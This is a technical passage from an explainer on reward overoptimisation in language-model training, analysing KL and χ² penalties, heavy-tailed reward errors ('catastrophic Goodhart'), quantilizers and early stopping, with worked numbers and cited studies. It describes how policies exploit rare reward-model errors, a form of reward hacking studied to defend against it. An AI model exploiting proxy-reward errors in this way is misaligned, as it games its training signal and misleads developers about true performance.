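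A proxy that overrates every response by ε also fails the KL condition, but you can easily fix this by subtracting ε from the floor. Errors that are small only on average are harder to handle, because the exponential in the condition gives enormous weight to rare, large errors.

### Why a small KL weight concentrates the policy

Dividing the reward by a small β turns slight differences in reward into very large differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that if two responses have equal reference probabilities and rewards 0.1 apart, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used.

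When the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response the policy favours. In one of the paper's simulations, one response had a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, while another had a probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1.00. The formula predicts that the optimal policy favours the first response when β is above about 0.13 and the second when it is below. In the simulation, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10. A developer who adjusts β can therefore change which response the policy favours without changing the reward.

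When answers get equal rewards, the penalty weight β doesn't affect their relative probabilities in the optimal policy. If a verifier gives every correct answer a 1, the correct answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to correct answers. In theory, then, weakening the penalty under a right-or-wrong reward removes the wrong answers and preserves the variety among the correct ones.

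When β is small, a slight change in the reward can nearly eliminate that variety. The verifier described earlier gives a 1 to both an honest derivation and an invented one, which the designers value at 1 and 0.5. Suppose the reference policy produces the honest response 90% of the time and the invented one 10%, and the reward for the invented response rises by 0.01. At β = 0.1, the probability of the invented response rises only from 10% to 10.9%. At β = 0.001, its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, so the policy produces it almost every time and the average true reward falls from 0.95 to about 0.50.

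A real model may also lose variety in its correct answers without any change in the reward. Its parameters usually cannot represent the reference policy restricted to correct answers, so training can only approximate it. In a toy example, Dymetman compares two candidates for a task with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the ideal policy would. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Calculated from the example's numbers, the penalised objective is higher for the first candidate when β is above about 0.064 and higher for the second when β is below that. Dymetman argues that lowering β further pushes a limited model towards fewer and fewer distinct correct answers, though the evidence for this mechanism comes from toy models.

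Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of variety to the training process. In a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes, gradient ascent on the average reward pushes towards each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Of two equally good outcomes, the one that starts out more common gets the stronger push, so its lead grows. They argue that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, and needs careful tuning. When answers are only right or wrong, however, a right answer's advantage shrinks as accuracy improves, so the drift towards the more common right answers slows.

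Their remedy divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The target probabilities are then proportional to the rewards, so a small reward error changes them much less when there are few possible outcomes. In the two-answer case, A's probability would change only from 0.5025 to 0.4975. But small errors on many outcomes can add up. If a million wrong answers each received a reward of 0.001, their combined probability would be a thousand times that of a single correct answer with a reward of 1.

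GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction that keeps the KL penalty. They set a threshold for a good response and adjust the rewards above it so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. Small errors in rewards well above the threshold then have no effect, as with the coarser rewards that Viswanathan and colleagues tested. The method moves the sensitivity to the threshold but doesn't remove it, because a tiny error there can still decide whether a response receives the adjustment.

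### What recent training recipes use

Training on human preferences typically still includes a KL penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Use of the penalty varies more for reasoning models, which mostly learn from verifiers.

Many of these recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common KL weight in training with verifiable rewards and treats a weight of 1 as a stress test. *Euston* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical statements true or false, uses a much lower weight of 0.001 and notes that this leaves the policy substantial freedom to move. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses 0.001 for school-level mathematics problems, as did Xu's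 experiments with slightly altered safety rewards.

When two rewards differ by at most 0.01, the upper bound on total variation distance is 0.125 at β = 0.04 and 5 at β = 0.001. The bound is useful at β = 0.04, but at β = 0.001 it rules nothing out, because total variation distance can't exceed 1. The large behavioural differences that Xu reports are therefore compatible with a penalised optimum that changes continuously with the reward.

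Some developers leave the penalty out. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that drops it as unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can give better results. The penalty can still help keep training stable. In controlled experiments with small models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* found that GRPO's error rose during training when rewards were sparse and the penalty was absent. However, the penalty in those experiments kept the policy close to the recent version that had generated the data, not to a fixed starting model.

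The KL penalty's weight in a configuration file may also be a poor guide to how strongly the penalty restrains the model. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that a correct estimate of the divergence can still push the model's parameters in the wrong direction. GRPO usually adds its estimate directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and the resulting updates do not optimise the stated objective. A simpler estimator added in the same place has no effect on the parameters on average, whatever the penalty's weight.

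Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using β between 0.05 and 1. The simpler estimator made training unstable at several values of β when it was part of the loss. Subtracting it from the reward instead gives correct updates on average, and models trained this way did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports its own correction to the estimator. The formula for π_β, and the smoothness that follows from it, apply only to the extent that training optimises the penalised objective.

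GRPO can undo this smoothing because it often divides the differences in reward within each group of responses by their standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are all correct, and four of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for their format. The standard deviation is 0.005, so after the division those four score +1 and the others −1, just as if four had been right and four wrong. Without the bonus, all eight would score 0, so even a tiny difference in reward makes the scores jump. Dividing by 0.005 has the same effect as leaving the reward differences unscaled and multiplying the KL weight β by 0.005, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0002 on this group.

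## When does a KL penalty fail, and what do other constraints add?

The limits on how far a KL-penalised policy can move assume that the reward error is small on every output. If the error is small only on average, one overrated response can dominate the policy. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a response once in a million times and the reward model overrates it by 10. If every other response scores 0, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of this response by exp(10/β). At β = 1 the factor is about 22,000, and the policy gives the response about 2% of the time. At β = 0.5 the factor is about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%. The probability reaches 50% near β = 0.72, where β · ln(1,000,000) equals 10.

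A rare response with reference probability p overtakes equally scored alternatives when its error exceeds about β · ln(1/p). Extra rarity adds little protection because the logarithm grows slowly. At β = 0.72, a one-in-a-million response needs an error of about 10, and a one-in-a-billion response needs about 15. At β = 0.001, an error of 0.014 is enough for the one-in-a-million response. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

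### When large errors are rare enough

Let X be the proxy's error on a response drawn from the reference policy. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if, for every number λ,

average of exp(λ(X − mean of X)) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

A normal distribution meets this condition with σ equal to its standard deviation. Roughly, a sub-Gaussian error is no more likely to take extreme values than a normal one.

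Now take any policy π whose KL divergence from the reference policy is K. The identity behind the closed-form optimum implies, for every positive λ, that

λ · (average of X under π) − K ≤ ln( average of exp(λX) under π_ref ).

Combining the two inequalities and dividing by λ gives

rise in the mean error ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, where it becomes

rise in the mean error ≤ σ√(2K).

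If σ is 0.1 and training moves the policy by 2 nats, the reward model's average overrating can grow by at most 0.2. This limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so the first small movements raise it most per nat. Moving the policy by just 0.01 nats already allows a rise of 0.14σ.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this inequality for the reward itself, and the same argument applies to the error. Mroueh also shows that, under a mild assumption about the reward, best-of-N sampling moves the policy by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. Picking the best of 64 responses therefore moves the policy by at most 3.2 nats and raises the mean error by at most 2.5σ. The inequality also limits the benefit of optimization, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the true reward cannot improve by more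 than the order of √K.

Developers may badly underestimate σ if they look only at typical outputs. The one-in-a-million error has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 1.9. Always giving that response uses 13.8 nats of KL divergence, and 1.9 × √(2 × 13.8) is about 10, so the bound correctly allows the whole error. The KL guarantee is valid for this reward model, but a test of average accuracy would not reveal how weak the guarantee is.

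### Catastrophic Goodhart

An error is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose that, under the reference policy, errors above t have probability 1/t² for every t of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. Consider a policy that raises their combined probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is about

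0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) − 0.001 ≈ 0.01 nats,

while the mean error rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. At β = 1, the policy gains 20 in proxy reward and pays a penalty of 0.01.

More extreme errors raise the mean even more per nat of KL divergence. Raising the probability of errors above 10 million to one in 100,000 adds 200 to the mean and about 0.0002 nats to the divergence. If the tail were exponential, with errors above t having probability exp(−t), giving errors above 20,000 a probability of 0.001 would raise the mean by 20 but add about 20 nats.

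Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens with every heavy-tailed reward that has a finite mean. Some policy reaches the target mean reward within the KL limit, no matter how high the target or how small the limit. They extend the proof to language models, using the fact that generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. With a light-tailed reward, limiting the KL divergence also limits the rise in mean reward, and the largest possible rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

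Together, these results describe a policy with an enormous proxy reward and no more true reward than the reference policy. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy in the example behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average true reward can fall by at most 0.001, so the "catastrophe" is that training achieves nothing. The policy would be dangerous only if its rare outputs could do enormous harm.

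### The case for optimism, and its main assumption

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. (An optimum exists for every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential.) The optimal policy weights each response by exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not change how strongly the policy favours responses with high true reward.

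If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.5, training raises each of them by 2 and moves the policy by 4 nats. Without the error, the same rise in V would have moved the policy by only 2 nats, so the error wastes half of the movement but does no other damage.

The researchers find the same divide when they optimise by picking at random among reference responses with proxy scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to its starting level if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. The weakness is therefore not specific to KL divergence. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score usually comes from one extreme error, so selecting for high scores mostly selects for errors.

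Even when the proxy's error is light-tailed, selecting by the proxy can fail if the error is not independent of the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a response in that middle range with an error above 9 is far more common than a response with a true reward above 10, so nearly all responses that score above 10 come from the middle range. Selecting by the proxy cannot raise the average true reward much above 1, however high the threshold.

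To see which case real reward models resemble, the researchers examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.026 in average reward for a KL divergence of about 13 nats, which is very little reward for that much divergence.

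This is encouraging evidence about two older reward models, but it only covers their scores, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The search also covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, which would explain why experiments find overoptimisation even with light-tailed scores. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training on human preferences.

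Capping the reward is a simple defence against heavy tails. The cap is harmless if extreme scores are meaningless, but it discards information if they reflect real outcomes. In the paper's example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Charging more for rare outputs

Another defence is to replace the KL divergence with one that charges more for making rare responses common. The *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence) is

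χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)²,

where the average runs over responses from the reference policy. If s is the standard deviation of the error under that policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

rise in the mean error ≤ s · √χ².

Unlike the KL bound, this one needs no assumption about the tail beyond a finite standard deviation. A small average squared error is enough, which is the quantity that developers can hope to measure. Always giving the one-in-a-million response has a χ² divergence of about a million, and 0.01 × √1,000,000 is 10, again the whole error. A policy with a χ² divergence of 1 could suffer a rise of only 0.01. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that moves by 0.01 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100. (Errors with a 1/t² tail have an infinite standard deviation, so the bound doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to a 1/t³ tail.)

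The two penalties lead to very different probabilities for the one-in-a-million response when it scores 10 and all others score 0:

| Penalty weight β | With a KL penalty | With a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.0011% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 0.5% |

A response's probability grows exponentially with its score divided by β under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the χ² penalty. The slower growth also holds back good responses that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy solves it 96% of the time with the KL penalty and 0.6% of the time with the χ² penalty. A developer can lower β to allow more improvement, but this also weakens the protection against reward errors.

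If the reward error is at most ε everywhere, the χ² penalty also keeps the policy's total variation distance within ε/(2β), the same limit as before, but it limits changes in rare behaviour much more tightly than the KL penalty does. The error can change the probability of any set of responses by at most ε/β times that set's probability under the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, an error of 0.01 at β = 0.001 can change the harmful rate by at most one percentage point. At the same weight, the KL penalty's limit, calculated earlier, allows almost any harmful rate.

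KL and χ² belong to a wider family, the *Rényi divergences*, which have an adjustable order a:

D_a = ln( average of (π(y)/π_ref(y))^a ) / (a − 1),

with the average again taken over the reference policy. As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At a = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as a grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the measure of coverage used earlier for regret.

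Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use this family to limit how far a heavy-tailed reward can rise. They assume that the probability of a reward above t is at most 2 · exp(−(t/k)^θ), where k sets the scale and a smaller θ allows a heavier tail. The tail is sub-Gaussian when θ is 2 and heavy when θ is below 1. They show that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward finite for these heavy tails, where a KL budget can fail to. The result doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t², whose tails are heavier than any θ allows.

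The researchers also show that the reward from best-of-N sampling grows no faster than the order of (ln N)^(1/θ). Raising N from 10 to 1,000 triples ln N, so the bound grows by a factor of about 1.7 at θ = 2 and 9 at θ = 0.5. Their experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token sequences chosen to attack a reward model. In these experiments, higher-order penalties reduced extreme proxy scores and kept the proxy closer to the reward used as the true one.

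### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* applies the χ² divergence to agents that act over many steps. Its proxies, as defined earlier, have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and may differ from it by any amount elsewhere. Measure the change in each reward from the reference policy to the new one in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The paper proves that

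true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ),

where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies. The proof splits the standardised proxy into ρ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder of size √(1 − ρ²). The remainder's average can rise by at most √(1 − ρ²) · √χ², so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

With ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. The inequality correctly does not guarantee a true gain for the policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response. If true rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, that policy's proxy gain is 47 standard deviations, but the term subtracted from it is 50, so the lower bound is negative.

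Training maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee an improvement, which would require the right-hand side to be positive for the policy that training finds. Checking this requires an estimate of ρ, which developers usually lack because they cannot observe the true reward.

The theorem concerns occupancy measures because small changes in an agent's actions can add up. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible mistake at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.04 nats per step, but the chance of making the mistake within 100 steps is 10% under the reference policy and 87% under the new one. The researchers prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can lower-bound true reward in general. For a chatbot that receives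 one score per response, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent.

The researchers compared the penalties in five environments: the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks from Pan and colleagues' experiments, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training. They estimated the occupancy ratios with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at each method's best penalty weight, and higher is better. The occupancy columns cover states and actions together.

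| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
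| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

The insulin task provides strong evidence for occupancy penalties, because penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. In the language-model task, the difference of 0.13 was smaller than the variation between seeds with the KL penalty, and the researchers used a larger reward model as the true reward. They also used the true reward to choose the best penalty weights, so a developer without access to it would probably get somewhat worse results.

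Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask how badly a policy could do under any true reward with correlation ρ to the proxy. They solve this worst case exactly. In the same units, it gives

true gain ≥ ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

Raising the proxy uses up part of the policy's movement, so an adversary can exploit only the rest. With ρ = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Training maximises the right-hand side directly.

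In the same five environments, this method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case measure favours a method trained to maximise it. The experiments also showed that the earlier method had trained its discriminator too little, so policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached, where the correlation gives no information about the true reward. More discriminator training reduced such visits.

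The new method still needs a value for ρ. The researchers tried several for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Because they chose these values by tuning, the guarantee holds only if the real correlation matches them.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

The χ² divergence also helps when developers learn a policy from a fixed set of comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose χPO, which changes one line of DPO (a method that fits the policy directly to comparisons). DPO expresses the reward through ln(π/π_ref), while χPO uses π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref), which has the same effect as adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1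 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these factors are 21 and 485 million.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. It measures how well the data cover π* by

A(π*) = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π*,

which equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). With a suitable β, the shortfall in true reward relative to π* shrinks like √(A(π*)/n), where n is the number of comparisons. This condition, *single-policy coverage*, requires good data only about the policy used for comparison. Guarantees for DPO instead need good data about every policy that training might choose, including those that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

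The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the network can represent the optimal policy. It also contains a factor of exp(2R), because near-unanimous comparisons provide little information about reward differences. With R = 5 the factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how coverage matters than for certifying a particular dataset. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences, since these may be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

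One of the paper's examples shows how a KL penalty alone can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives a safe answer half of the time and each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other rare answer and all remaining responses are worth 0. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons may well contain neither rare answer, so the fitted reward can easily swap their values. If it does, then at β = 0.05 the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer about 96% of the time, while χPO's optimum gives it about 0.5% of the time. DPO can avoid this mistake with a larger β, but the paper also constructs a harder case in which no β works well.

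The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, with GPT-4o judging its summaries against a baseline. After one pass through the data at β = 0.05, the win rate was 56.5% for χPO and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, the rates fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, the rates after four passes were 51.6% for χPO and 0.5% for DPO. Since χPO adds a second penalty, the same β restrains it more, and part of its advantage may come from this stronger restraint. It is still much less sensitive than DPO to a poor choice of β or too much training.

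### Mixing policies and capping probabilities

The simplest constraint needs no assumption about the reward. For each prompt, use the trained policy π with probability α and the reference policy otherwise:

π_mix = α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref.

The probability of any set of outputs then differs from its reference value by α · |π(set) − π_ref(set)|, which is at most α. If two trained policies are each mixed with the reference policy in this way, the mixtures are also within total variation distance α of each other, however different the rewards used in training. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a mixture with α = 0.1 has an expected true reward at most 0.1 below the reference policy's. But users also receive only a tenth of any improvement from training.

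Like every limit on total variation distance, this one gives weak protection against rare harm. The system must also choose between policies once for the whole response, or once for the whole task if it is an agent. If it chose again at every token with α = 0.01, a 500-token response would have a 99% chance of including at least one token from the trained policy.

Capping probability ratios protects better against rare harm than a KL penalty does. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Taylor proposed it in 2016, and *Correlated Proxies* lists it among the alternatives to its own method. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the average of any harm that cannot be negative grows by at most the same factor. With q = 0.01, that factor is 100, so a harmful rate of 0.1% can reach 10%, while a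 rate of one in a million can reach only one in 10,000.

The cap also bounds the true reward lost to a small average error. The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward of all policies that respect the cap, so by the coverage bound on regret, its true reward is at most 2δ/q below that of the best such policy, where δ is the average error under the reference policy. In the one-in-a-million example, δ is 0.00001, so the shortfall at q = 0.01 is at most 0.002. The drawback is that, at this q, a correct answer with a reference probability of one in a million can never become more likely than one in 10,000.

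However, a cap does not make behaviour change smoothly. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and the quantilizer picks from the top half, it always gives the higher-scoring one, so a tiny error can switch its answer. The cap limits the damage from such a jump but does not prevent it, whereas KL and χ² penalties make the change gradual.

### Methods without a comparable guarantee

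Some training methods also mix in the reference policy or its data, but the limit of α does not apply to them. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics training in which the reward was reliable but accuracy on new problems eventually fell. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its peak accuracy and continued training with KL weights from 0.001 to 1. Weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1 prevented it because the model almost stopped learning.

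The researchers attribute the decline partly to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), penalizes a policy only slightly for abandoning responses that the reference policy often gives. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, a policy that always gives one of them has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, while the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is infinite. They found that raising β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) much more than KL(π_ref ‖ π).

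*ARMOR* adds a correct response from the reference policy to each group of training samples, and optimises the mixture of the two policies. This prevented the decline in accuracy and allowed further gains. But the researchers use the mixture only during training. They evaluate the trained policy on its own, and that policy can differ from the reference policy by more than α. The results also concern poor generalisation under a correct reward, so they are only indirect evidence about reward errors.

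Another method adds *pretraining gradients* to the updates from the reward. These are updates that keep the model good at predicting text from its pretraining data. OpenAI used them in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, to reduce the loss of other abilities. They don't directly limit how the model responds to a user's prompt, so a mis-scored response can still become common.

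Developers can also interpolate between the weights of the reference model and the trained model, for example by averaging them. Unlike mixing outputs, this does not limit behaviour, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights. With weights of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, it always outputs 0. Averaging those weights gives 0.5 and 0.5, and the network then outputs a quarter of its input. Averaging may work well in practice, but developers have to test the resulting model as a new one.

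## Does stopping optimisation early limit the effect of reward errors?

A developer can also stop training sooner without changing the objective. Training starts at the reference policy and moves away from it in small steps, so a short run leaves little time for the policy to learn to exploit a rare mistake in the reward. This works even if the error is large on some outputs and small only on average, provided the reference policy rarely produces those outputs. It fails if the reward overrates something the model already does often. The best stopping point also depends on the true reward, which the developer usually cannot observe.

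### How far an error can push a short run

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a limit on how far a reward error can move a policy in a fixed amount of training. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on every output except those in a set Z, where they differ by at most Δ. Train one policy on each reward from the same starting point. Up to time T, the total variation distance between the two policies stays within a tolerance τ if

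initial probability of Z ≤ 2τ / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here B is the length of the longest feature vector, the list of numbers the model uses to represent an output. When the steps are small, T is the learning rate times the number of steps. With B = T = 1, a reward gap of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000, so the mis-scored outputs may have a combined initial probability of at most 9 in a million. At T = 2, this limit falls to about 4 in 10 billion.

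The proof uses the fact that an output's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its current probability. The outputs in Z therefore contribute almost nothing while they are rare, and Shang and colleagues show that they stay rare for long enough. This keeps the gradients of the two rewards close, and so the policies stay close too. The same is true of an error that is small on every output, because it also changes the gradient only slightly. For a fixed amount of this idealised training, the policy changes continuously with the reward, even at an exact tie, where the optimal policy jumps.

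The constant is very pessimistic. Suppose a model chooses between two responses of equal true reward and initially gives one of them a probability of one in a million, and the proxy overrates that response by 1. Without a penalty, the optimal policy under the proxy always chooses the overrated response. But if the two responses share no features and B is 1, training with exact gradients takes a T of about 500,000 to raise that response's probability to one half, while the theorem's limit becomes uninformative at a T of about 1.5.

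The change is also abrupt. After 99.8% of that time, the response's probability is still only about 1 in 2,000, and it rises to one half in the remaining 0.2%. Tests of the policy during training would give little warning.

A real network can get there much faster because its responses share features. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, each output y has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. The logit changes at the rate

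Σ π(z) · A(z) · (φ(z) · φ(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs z, A(z) is z's advantage over the current average reward, and φ(z) · φ(y) measures how similar the features of z and y are. A rare output can therefore become common because training rewards outputs that resemble it. For example, a reward model that slightly favours hedging will strengthen hedging in common answers, and this also raises the probability of extreme hedging that the policy has never produced.

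Stopping early gives no protection, even after a very short run, if the overrated output is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxy rewards on a small set of outputs, both of which overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The first proxy makes its errors on rare, bad outputs. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, so stopping at the right time more than doubles it. The second proxy overrates an output that is common from the start, and the true reward falls as soon as optimisation begins.

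### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on how quickly training raises the true reward. An output that scores below the policy's current average usually loses probability, and training keeps raising that average, so whether a bad output scores −0.5 or −0.9 hardly matters. They call such an error *benign*, unless the underrated output is the best one. An error on a very improbable output is also benign, but only if the run is short enough that the output stays improbable.

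A *harmful* error gives a bad output too high a score. If the bad output scores higher than the best output, the policy may settle on it. A middling score can also do harm if the bad output starts out more common than the best one, because the policy first concentrates on the bad output and then takes a long time to move away from it.

Mediocre outputs can trap a policy in the same way, so an error that underrates them can be beneficial. In one simulation, the best output had a true reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When training used the true reward, the policy moved to the 0.8 output and stalled there. When the proxy wrongly gave that output −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The researchers prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. If the best output has initial probability p, escaping the mediocre output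 takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), compared with at most order 1/p when the proxy underrates the mediocre output.

These theorems assume a single prompt, exact gradients, very small steps and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. The researchers tested whether the categories matter in practice by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then compared how well different measures of a reward model's accuracy predicted the gain in true reward.

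Their alternative to standard accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's current average, since training would move away from them anyway. It usually predicted the gain better than standard accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. The categories explain some, but not most, of the gap between accuracy and usefulness.

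Shang and colleagues also tested the theory on partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. If one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the stricter reward. In some other cases, it learned both quickly with partial credit, and training with the stricter reward failed. The effect of a reward therefore depends on what the starting model can do, as well as on how far the reward is from the true reward.

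### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains overoptimisation geometrically. As in STARC, each policy's occupancy measure is a point and each reward function is a direction. The points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise.

Training can be pictured as a path that always climbs the proxy as steeply as possible. From a point inside the polytope, the path runs straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises along this stretch. Eventually the path meets a face, which blocks it, so it turns and continues along the face. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall.

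The geometry is easy to calculate for a single prompt with three responses, where the possible policies form a triangle. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the proxy swaps the first two, giving 0.9, 1 and 0. Starting from equal probabilities, the optimisation path moves away from C until C's probability reaches zero, where A has a probability of 0.47 and B has 0.53. This raises the true reward from 0.63 to 0.947. The path then follows the edge towards B, and the true reward falls to 0.90. The proxy reward rises along both stretches, but the first mainly removes C, which has the lowest reward under both measures, while the second only moves probability from A to B, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

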